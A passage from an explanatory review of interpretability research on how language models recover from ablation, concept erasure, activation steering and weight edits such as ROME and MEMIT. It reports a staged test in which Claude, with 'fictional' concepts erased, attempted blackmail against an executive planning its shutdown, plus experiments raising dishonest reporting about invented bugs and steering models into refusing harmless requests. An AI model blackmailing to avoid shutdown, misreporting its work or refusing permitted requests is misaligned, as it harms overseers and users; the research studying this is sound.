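This need not conflict with the strong response that Ahmad and colleagues found in the suppressing head, because a network can contain both mechanisms, and a head with a negative slope may already be helping. In the figures from Gong and colleagues, the backups' combined direct contribution was positive in the intact model and grew when the name movers were removed. Some of the repair in GPT-2 Small therefore comes from heads taking over, and some from weaker suppression.

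Even these backup heads are not fully independent of the name movers. Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to move names too. They interpret this as evidence that both kinds of head respond to the same signal that a name is needed, which the earlier name movers normally clear once they have moved the name. This kind of backup protects against the loss of a name mover, but it would not protect against the loss of the component that writes the signal, because neither kind of head would then have anything to respond to.

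The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of repair, in which they removed the main components and held one candidate at a time at its normal output. The scores agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also tested induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, in eight other models. The heads their method chose did better than random heads in all eight, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads, a fairer comparison, in only five.

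Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. They suggest that some jobs may be too basic, and others too complex, for several heads to share. A model that has backups for moving a name may therefore lack them for responding calmly to an insult, which these experiments didn't test.

### Recovering from damaged text

Language models can also give the right answer when part of the prompt is missing or misspelt. This is not evidence of redundancy across layers, because the damage is to the input and every layer still works. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, treat it as a problem related to repair after ablation but distinct from it.

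Garg and Beck trained small transformers without MLPs on arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced or blanked some of the numbers and asked for the next one. The models could often continue the sequence correctly, although they had never trained on damaged examples. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with missing, replaced or misspelt words. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased.

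Restoring the undamaged activations at one position at a time in a damaged prompt showed where the recovery happened. In the first layer of a 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the damaged positions made almost no difference, and restoring the undamaged ones accounted for most of the effect. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

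The pattern suggests that later layers rely increasingly on the intact parts of the prompt. A sequence with one number missing usually contains enough other numbers to reveal the rule, so much of the redundancy is in the text. The same may be true when a model recognises an angry email despite several missing words, because the remaining words also express anger.

Garg and Beck found that, on average, this recovery did not depend on any single layer's attention. When they removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer at a time in one of their small models, accuracy averaged over the layers stayed close to normal. One layer could still be critical despite this average, however, and these models did only arithmetic.

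Garg and Beck increased a small model's tolerance for damage by fine-tuning it on moderately damaged sequences, without changing the number of layers. The model could then answer half the questions correctly with 90% of the numbers damaged, up from 40% before fine-tuning.

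## Removing or adding a concept at one layer and at many

Erasure removes a single concept from the residual stream but leaves every component running, unlike deleting a layer or an attention head. It removes the information about that concept carried forward from earlier layers. If the concept is readable again a few layers later, either the erasure was incomplete or a later component has recomputed it.

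### Projecting out a direction

Let h be the residual stream vector at some layer and d a vector of length 1 along the concept's direction. Linear erasure subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

A residual stream with only two dimensions might represent "this noun is plural" along the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). If one noun's vector is h = (5, 0), the strength of "plural" is h·d = 3. Subtracting 3d = (1.8, 2.4) leaves h′ = (3.2, −2.4), and h′·d = 0. If another noun's vector is h = (2, 6), the strength is 6, and subtracting 6d leaves h′ = (−1.6, 1.2), so h′·d is again 0. A probe along d now gives the same result for both nouns. They still differ in the direction perpendicular to d, which the subtraction doesn't change.

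Erasure subtracts however much of the concept is present, so the amount depends on the input. It is equivalent to steering with a strength of −(h·d), which brings the concept to exactly zero.

### Whether an erased concept comes back

A single projection is often not enough to remove a property, because a probe may find it along several directions. Elazar et al. (2021) addressed this with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states, projected out the direction it found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered states.

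The main experiments altered only BERT's last layer. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries did hardly any harm, although probes could detect those boundaries well. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on a property.

They also erased properties at one earlier layer at a time and probed the layers above it. Later layers could often make the property at least partly readable again. This is possible because the method hides a property only from linear probes. Suppose singular nouns have the value −1 or +1 along some direction, equally often, and plural nouns always have the value 0. The averages are the same, so logistic regression can do no better than give every noun the same probability. But an MLP with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values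 can separate them perfectly, and the next layer has such neurons.

If a property returns at later layers after being removed at an earlier one, that is better evidence for the robustness argument than finding the property at thirty layers of an intact model, because it shows that later layers can rebuild what was lost. It doesn't show that the rebuilt property can affect the model's behaviour.

Would the model cope if the property were erased at every layer, leaving no chance to rebuild it? Repeated projection is too crude for this, because it can remove dozens of directions at each layer and ruin the model for unrelated reasons. In 2023 Belrose, who also led the work on the tuned lens, and others published a gentler method called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a theorem: no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the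 same for every label. LEACE equalises those averages while changing the vectors as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. If the data vary in every direction, the formula is

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average vector, W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, and P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label after rescaling. For a property with two labels, such as singular and plural, it removes a single direction.

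Belrose and co-authors used LEACE to erase a concept from the input to every layer, a procedure they called concept scrubbing. They worked from the first layer to the last because each erasure changes the next layer's input. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models more than doubled their prediction error, measured in bits per byte, while erasing an equal number of random directions barely changed it.

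So these models need whatever the part-of-speech directions carry, even if they could rebuild some of it after a single erasure. Those directions may carry more than grammar, because part of speech is closely tied to which word is present. Erasing random directions controls for the amount of damage but not for that overlap. Other properties are easier to separate from a task. Erasing gender from BERT's final representations of short biographies left a classifier able to identify the person's profession about as well as before.

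### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for whatever concepts a model was in a position to mention, rather than properties chosen in advance, such as part of speech and gender. They then removed the concepts they found or exchanged them for others. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

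Their instrument is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Where the logit lens leaves out all the later layers, the J-lens replaces them with an estimate of their average effect,

J(i) = average of ∂x(n) at position t′ / ∂x(i) at position t

which is a table showing how much each number in the final vector changes when one nudges each number at layer i. The average covers a thousand passages of text and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words the model might produce much later. The reading is then

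JLens(x(i)) = Norm[J(i) x(i)] W_U

For every token in the vocabulary, this gives one direction at each layer, pointing towards states in which the model is more likely to output that token at some point. Typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the set of vectors that can be made by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

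The researchers number layers by depth, from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top. The J-lens gives meaningful readings from about layer 38 to layer 92. Below that band the readings are mostly noise, and above it they turn into predictions of the next token. The noise in the early layers could be a failure of the lens, as they acknowledge, but a test that doesn't use the lens also points to layer 38. They gave the model a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers the residual stream reflected the proportions of the blend, but from around layer 38 it settled close to one country or the other.

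Outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, so replication depends on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The lens's top reading was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of 34, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article reproduces the readings but not the interventions.

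The lens also misses much of what the model uses. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage, the word fitted the passage's tense and grammatical number and was the right part of speech, but the names of those properties rarely or never appeared in the readings. They did appear when the question asked Claude to name the property.

Even a concept that appears may be irrelevant to the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. Claude then answered as if the passage were French when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Before the swap, "Spanish" had been about equally readable in both kinds of task.

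### Suppressing the J-space across a band of layers

To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues erased the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers. They spared any token that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking the answer itself. The light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers.

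Even the heavy version barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge sentiment or grammar, or find an answer in a given passage. Performance was worst on questions that need an unstated middle step, where accuracy fell to near zero. On translation, summaries, analogies and open trivia questions, the model fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing erased. Accuracy on school maths problems held up much better when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

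Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The results on exam questions and open trivia suggest a narrower conclusion, because Claude could still pick out a fact from a list of options but often couldn't produce one unaided. The models with deleted layers similarly recognised answers they could no longer generate.

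Two of the experiments come closer to interaction patterns. In one, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness while they erased the ten most active directions in layers 38 to 54 only. The replies remained fluent, but a detached, mechanical tone largely replaced the language of feeling and sensation. The same happened when Claude described an imagined person's experience. Erasing concepts in less than a fifth of the model's depth can therefore change its tone without making it incoherent.

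The other was a staged test in which an AI system could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were erased at layers 38 to 92, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its stated suspicion that the scenario was a test had been one reason it behaved well, but in most of the altered runs it still declined on ethical grounds. Because the model had more than one reason to decline, it usually still did so when one was removed at all of those layers.

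### One concept in two forms

If only a small part of a concept's representation in the stream is in J-space form, the rest might serve as a backup. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 questions with an unstated middle step, such as "China" in a question that describes the country without naming it. They built an ordinary direction for the middle step from average activations, then split it into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of its variation, and a remainder.

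| What they exchanged for another concept | Answers that changed to match (%) |
|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal values | 6 |

The last two rows show how the remainder had its effect. When the experimenters changed only the remainder, later layers wrote the changed concept into J-space, which then changed the answer. Blocking that step removed most of the effect. So the stream contains the concept in two forms, but for this task the remainder works mainly through the J-space form rather than as an independent copy.

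Another experiment suggests a shared representation. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" at every position across a band of middle layers, and Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy for each kind of question, the edit would have affected at most one copy. This is good evidence against separate copies in different directions, but not against copies at different depths, because the exchange overwrote the concept throughout the band. The method also failed often. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a double-strength exchange. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for number words.

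A concept can support different behaviours depending on the layers where it is available. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that hint at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and a visit to the Louvre. Claude had to name the country or, in a second version, a different one. They erased the direction for "France" over one of two ranges of layers.

| Layers with "France" erased | Asked to name the country | Asked for a different country |
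|---|---|---|
| None | Says "France" | Almost always avoids "France" |
| 38 to 54 | Still says "France" | Wrongly says "France" about five times as often |
| 75 to 92 | Less likely to say "France" | Avoids "France" even more reliably |

The last row shows that naming the country relies on the concept in the late layers, yet the model could still name the country after the concept was erased in the early layers. Layers above 54 must therefore have recovered "France" from information outside the erased direction. This recovery was enough for naming but came too late for avoidance, which uses the concept earlier. A local change can therefore disrupt a behaviour that depends on a concept even when later layers recover the concept.

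### Erasing what training had added

Gurnee and colleagues also applied erasure to a newly trained behaviour. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks and each time added a question asking it to reflect on what it was doing. They fine-tuned the model on reflections grounded in ethical principles, and only the text of the reflections counted towards the training error. The later tests never asked for a reflection.

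The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report its progress. The second used 100 role-plays in which the model was instructed to deceive the user. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-lens readings. In both the original and the trained model, the researchers then erased the directions for such words throughout the band, 176 of them for the first test and 63 for the second.

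| Average dishonesty score (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Original model | Trained model | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs, nothing erased | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Invented bugs, ethics directions erased | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Deceptive roles, nothing erased | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Deceptive roles, ethics directions erased | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In the first test, nearly all the gain disappeared. In the second, erasure raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.05 to 0.23, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as reversing part of the gain. But erasure also made the original model more dishonest, and when both models underwent the same erasure, about three-quarters of the gain remained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining gain depends on concepts missing from their word list, or on changes that the lens can't detect.

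So a learned behaviour can depend almost entirely on one family of concepts, even if those concepts are readable at many layers. Because the concepts were erased across the whole band of layers, the experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour would have persisted if they had been erased at only one.

### Adding an opposing signal

Erasure can only bring a concept down to zero, but steering can push it past zero. In the toy model, layers 5, 9 and 14 write 5 units of "the user is upset", and the model answers gently if at least 2 remain. Now let layer 17 add −6 units. The total falls to −1 and the gentle answer is lost, however many layers wrote the 5 units:

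| How the 5 units were written (invented numbers) | Units left if the largest writer is deleted | Units left if layer 17 adds −6 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer writes 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Three layers write 3, 1 and 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ten layers write 0.5 each | 4.5 | −1 |

Spreading the writing of a concept over more layers protects it against deletion but not against an opposing write, because the effect of an opposing write depends only on the total amount written. Duplicates would help if they raised that total, since an opposing write of −6 does little against 50 units, but the person or training process choosing the opposing write can also choose a larger one.

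Later layers may offset part of an opposing write, which is one reason steering needs some force. If layer 18 offsets half of what layer 17 writes, as neighbouring layers partly do in many models, the −6 counts as only −3. That leaves 2 units, just enough for a gentle answer. An opposing write of −12 would count as −6 and leave −1, too little for one.

An intervention also has to use the right direction. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude choose an item, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped in a different item by replacing either the J-space part of the concept or the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced the J-space part and in 5% when they replaced the remainder.

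The choice of layer also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one pass, going through 21 and 42 to reach 49. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the 21 with another value by adding the difference between the two numbers' average vectors at a single layer. Within a narrow range around layer 71, this was enough to change the final answer to match the new value. At earlier or later layers it had no effect. For the 42, the effective range was around layer 79.

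The same method works on a pattern of interaction such as refusal. In 2024 Arditi and others found a direction associated with refusing requests in each of 13 open chat models. When they added this direction at one layer, at every token position, the models began to refuse harmless requests, and the other layers did not restore the normal response.

### Recovery from steering

A model can sometimes recover from steering while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday or academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, they added the steering direction at layer 33 for every token the model generated. In the four smaller models, they steered at a single layer about halfway through the model or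 slightly later.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100. Without steering, answers averaged around 90. For each direction, McKenzie and colleagues set the strength so that first attempts would average about 30. They therefore chose the size of the drop, but steering at one layer was enough to produce it in every model, including the largest, which had dozens of layers after the steered one.

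Llama-3.3-70B stopped and explicitly started again in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers. About half of these restarts, or 3.8% of all steered answers, led to a better answer. The smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of their answers. None of the 7,892 answers given without steering contained a restart. In one example, Llama began an explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, although a stray reference to optics remained.

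Here the model recovers over successive tokens, through the text it has generated. The layers above 33 had already failed to prevent the irrelevant words. Once generated, those words became input to the next pass, where they could serve as evidence that the answer had gone off topic. McKenzie and colleagues checked this by giving an unsteered Llama an off-topic opening to continue. It attempted to correct itself in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. The steered model attempted to correct itself in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a correction without any disturbance inside the model, and steering seems to interfere with correction.

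The text of the correction explains only about half of the improvement that follows it. McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic opening of matching length and let it carry on. This helped, but answers that followed one of the model's own corrections improved 2.1 times as much. Silencing 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while silencing random features did not reduce them, so these features contribute to restarts. The experiments don't establish whether they offset the steering in later layers or mainly make the model more likely to write a correction.

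Restarts were most common at steering strengths slightly below the one that brought the average score to 30. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repetition. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where the model returned to the subject without comment.

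## Editing stored facts in the weights of one or a few layers

Unlike steering and erasure, which last only for a single run, a weight edit is permanent, and researchers can confine it to one weight matrix in one layer. Such an edit therefore closely tests the robustness argument's claim about changing a single layer. Most of these experiments change one fact at a time, such as which city a landmark is in.

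### An MLP as a lookup table

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares the MLP part of a layer to a memory of key-value pairs, with one pair per neuron. The key is the pattern the neuron detects, and the value is the vector it adds to the residual stream.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, apply the idea to the whole table W_out instead of single neurons. Let k be the list of numbers inside the MLP just before W_out, and v the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. Writing W for W_out,

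v = Wk

The key is now the entire pattern of activity that a name such as "Space Needle" produces, and the value is the layer's output, which carries information about the named thing. If one name had the key (1, 0) and another had (0, 1), the two columns of the weight matrix W would be their values, and either could be changed without affecting the other. Real keys overlap, so changing the value for one name also shifts the values for others.

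### Tracing a fact to a layer

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, predicts "Seattle". They

1. ran the model normally and saved the residual stream at every token and layer,
2. ran it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually loses the answer,
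3. repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved vector at one token and one layer.

The score for each vector is the probability of "Seattle" it brings back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with one vector restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from about 27% to 8.5% on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the name raised it by 8.7 percentage points.

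A vector at layer 15 also contains whatever the layers below have added, so this result doesn't show which layer added the fact. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP instead, the effect was generally negligible. They had to restore ten neighbouring MLPs at once to gain 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs at the same token gained 1.6. This suggests that several MLPs build up the fact together.

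In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it higher up helped almost as much as before. Apparently the middle MLPs turn the name into facts about it, the stream carries those facts upwards, and attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well.

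### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), tests this by changing W in a single layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key, k*. It puts the name after several short random texts, records the activations inside the MLP at the name's last token, and averages them.

Next they use gradient descent to find a value, v*, that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing. No weight has changed yet, and at this stage the method amounts to steering at one token.

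The last step writes the pair into the table. The new table Ŵ must return v* for k* while disturbing other pairs as little as possible, which gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarises how keys vary across a large sample of Wikipedia text. The update is called rank-one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Multiplying it out for any other key k shows how far the edit reaches:

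Ŵk − Wk = s(k) × (v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For the Space Needle, s is 1 and the output changes by the full amount. A reworded question whose key has s = 0.9 gets 90% of the change, and a question about another tower whose key has s = 0.2 gets 20% of the change toward Paris. Overlap between keys therefore lets an edit apply to new wordings, but it also alters the output for subjects the edit should not affect.

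Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact dataset. After each edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer.

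### Why MEMIT uses several layers

A follow-up by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers, partly because tracing in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, had pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 rather than to a single one. Earlier work had also found that models tolerate edits better when each weight changes less.

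MEMIT first finds the vector z that the stream should contain after layer 8 for each fact. Then it edits the layers from the bottom up. If h is what the stream contains after layer 8 at that point in the procedure, layer l learns to add

r(l) = (z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

Suppose the stream is 6 units short of z. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, or 1 unit, layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remaining 5 units, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever is left. The procedure measures the gap again after each edit because every edit changes what the later layers compute. This splits the fact across six layers without storing a spare copy, so deleting one of them would remove about a sixth of the change, unless other layers compensated.

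The two methods also handle conflicts between facts differently. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the table to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. A compromise of this kind allows thousands of facts to share the same tables. The difference is large at 10,000 edits of GPT-J:

| GPT-J on CounterFact (%) | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, reworded prompt | Right answer preferred for similar subjects |
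|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, all edits together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so chance is 50%. ROME had begun to degrade by 32 edits, and after 10,000 the model scored no better than chance.

### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

ROME and MEMIT both choose their layers by tracing, and both work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they work because they edit the layers where the fact is stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Then they used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured how much the new answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible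 rise.

The strength of the trace at a layer hardly predicted whether an edit there would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need care because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with reworded prompts, other editing methods, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer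 to a prompt with a noisy subject, the same input that tracing uses.

Meng and colleagues found that, on average, ROME generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing effects also peaked. This can be true even if the location of a particular fact doesn't indicate where to edit that fact.

### Overriding without removing

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because it overrides information that other layers have accumulated. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit above the original location can outweigh what the lower layers wrote to the residual stream. An edit below it could also work, since the upper layers use the stream as a key to look up facts, and the edit changes that key.

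It seemed surprising that an edit could work in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact, because rearranging a transformer's layers damages its performance. Later experiments that swapped layers make this less surprising. Neighbouring middle layers represent information in a shared way and can often be reordered with little damage, so the edited layer can write the fact in a form that later layers can use.

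In the toy model of the gentle answer, layer 12 could cancel the output of layers 5 and 9 without altering either layer. ROME does something similar, but only when the input produces the key that the edit targets. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of GPT-2 XL and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model contributed to the answer before and after editing. In later layers, the MLPs' contributions followed a similar pattern for edited and original facts, but attention responded far more strongly to the edited signal. That signal is much stronger than an ordinary memory. GPT-2 XL gave original facts an average probability of about 5%, and ROME's replacements about 87%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact but leave it encoded. Knowledge that an edit was supposed to remove can sometimes be recovered.

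He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that after a ROME edit, the old answer was still among GPT-J's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. This alone is weaker evidence that the old fact survived the edit, because a common answer such as "France" might rank in the top ten for many questions about countries, whether or not the model still stores the particular fact.

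### Rewording, related facts and two-step questions

A model that had really learned that the Space Needle was in Paris would also change the country, language and time zone it associates with the landmark. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects, and reports that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them consistently. An edit can also fail to carry over when the sentence is reversed. Meng and colleagues note that changing the Space Needle's location does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle, because that fact has a different key.

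Edits at higher layers carry over less well to reworded questions. He et al. compared GPT-J's keys for a subject in an original question and in a rephrased one. The cosine similarity between the keys fell from about 0.8 at layer 5 to 0.5 at layer 25. In one of their tests, the model gave the new answer to 92.5% of rephrased questions after an edit at layer 5, but to 31.7% after an edit at layer 20.

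Edits can also fail on questions with an unstated middle step. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and someone asks which country the world's tallest building is in. The model has to work out "Burj Khalifa" before it can use the new fact. If it does so at layer 12, an edit at layer 5 can't help because that layer has already run, and any older version of the fact in the upper layers can supply the answer. By contrast, an edit that changes which building is tallest must take effect before the model looks up the building's country.

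He and colleagues tried to satisfy both requirements by inserting the same fact at several layers. They computed a full ROME edit for each layer separately, then loaded all the edits into one model. In the table, the middle columns show the share of two-step questions answered correctly without written reasoning. The last column, measured on a separate set of 100 edits, shows the share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the right answer.

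| Layers of GPT-J edited | Edited fact is the first step (%) | Edited fact is the second step (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

After the edit at layer 5, the model answered 79.7% of direct questions about the second fact with the new answer, but used the new fact in only 3.9% of the two-step questions. Some of those failures may reflect GPT-J's general weakness at such questions. But adding copies of the fact at other layers raised the two-step figure to 39.8%, so a large part of the problem was that the fact wasn't available at the layers where it was needed.

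This is one of the few experiments in which researchers deliberately duplicated content. The duplicates made the fact usable in more situations, as the robustness argument predicts. But each was strong enough to produce the new answer alone, and together they overrode other information. The model applied the edited fact to similar subjects, and its text became repetitive. In up to 56% of the two-step questions that it could otherwise have answered correctly, it gave the edited middle step instead of the final answer, compared with 3% before editing.

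### How editing performs now

Many reported success rates are too high because of how researchers measure them. A common test uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the expected answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. If the answer is "New York City" and the model starts with "Los", the test counts one error but then gives the model "New", which makes "York" easy to predict. In ordinary use, the model would continue from "Los". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method it tested did worse when the model had to build on its own output, and that the weaker methods lost most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same gap, especially after aggressive updates. Even when the model writes freely, the test examines only its text. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that the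 usual tests can't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one internally.

Long sequences of edits do more damage than single edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied successive ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-J and found that facts about similar subjects steadily deteriorated before the model failed altogether. One possible reason is the overlap s(k). If each of 1,000 later edits shifts the value of an earlier edit by 1% of that edit's original change, the shifts add up to about 32% of the original change when their directions are random, but ten times the original change when they all point the same way.

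Some of the early collapses happened simply because the original ROME did not use the averaged key throughout its formula. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original failed within 100 successive edits, while a corrected version made 5,000 without collapse.

Some newer methods avoid this problem, but others still have it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares leading editors over 10,000 edits and finds that they do much better when the edits are made in a single batch, which still works at that scale, than when they are made one after another. The weights evidently have room for that many new facts, so making the edits sequentially must cause much of the damage. The paper proposes a sequential method that produces exactly the same model as a batch would. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*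 (2026) attributes collapse to edits gradually distorting the dominant directions in the original weight matrices, which support the model's general abilities.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the editing methods that last longer all rescale the gradients behind each new value using running statistics, and that performance collapses at once without this step. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In the paper's selected examples, its edits survived 20,000 successive changes to Llama-3-8B, while competing methods often lost early edits or produced broken text.

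Much shorter sequences can still cause problems when the edits concern the same subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for this problem and tests how well the edited models follow instructions. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Such edits would interfere under ROME's formula because its key depends on the subject and not on the question, so every edit about the Space Needle rewrites the value for nearly the same key.

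### From facts to habits

Editing one layer is enough to change a model's answer, even though several layers contribute to recalling the original fact. The other layers don't restore the old answer to a direct question, but they do preserve much of the related knowledge, including connected facts, the reverse of the edited sentence, and often the old fact itself when the model is asked about it indirectly. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in only one place. Because related knowledge can survive an edit that changes the answer, its survival is also poor evidence that the answer was hard to change.

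Interaction patterns, such as a habit of answering upset people gently, differ from facts in ways that matter for both findings. ROME needs a subject with a recognisable last token, which serves as the key, and a short answer that it can optimise. The habit has neither, because many different messages can trigger it and it affects the wording of a whole reply. *CounterMoral* (2026) extends ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, but it uses the last token of the phrase describing an action as the key, so each edit is still attached to a particular action. An edit attached to one insult might not change the model's response to any other insult, which would make the habit more robust to editing than a fact.

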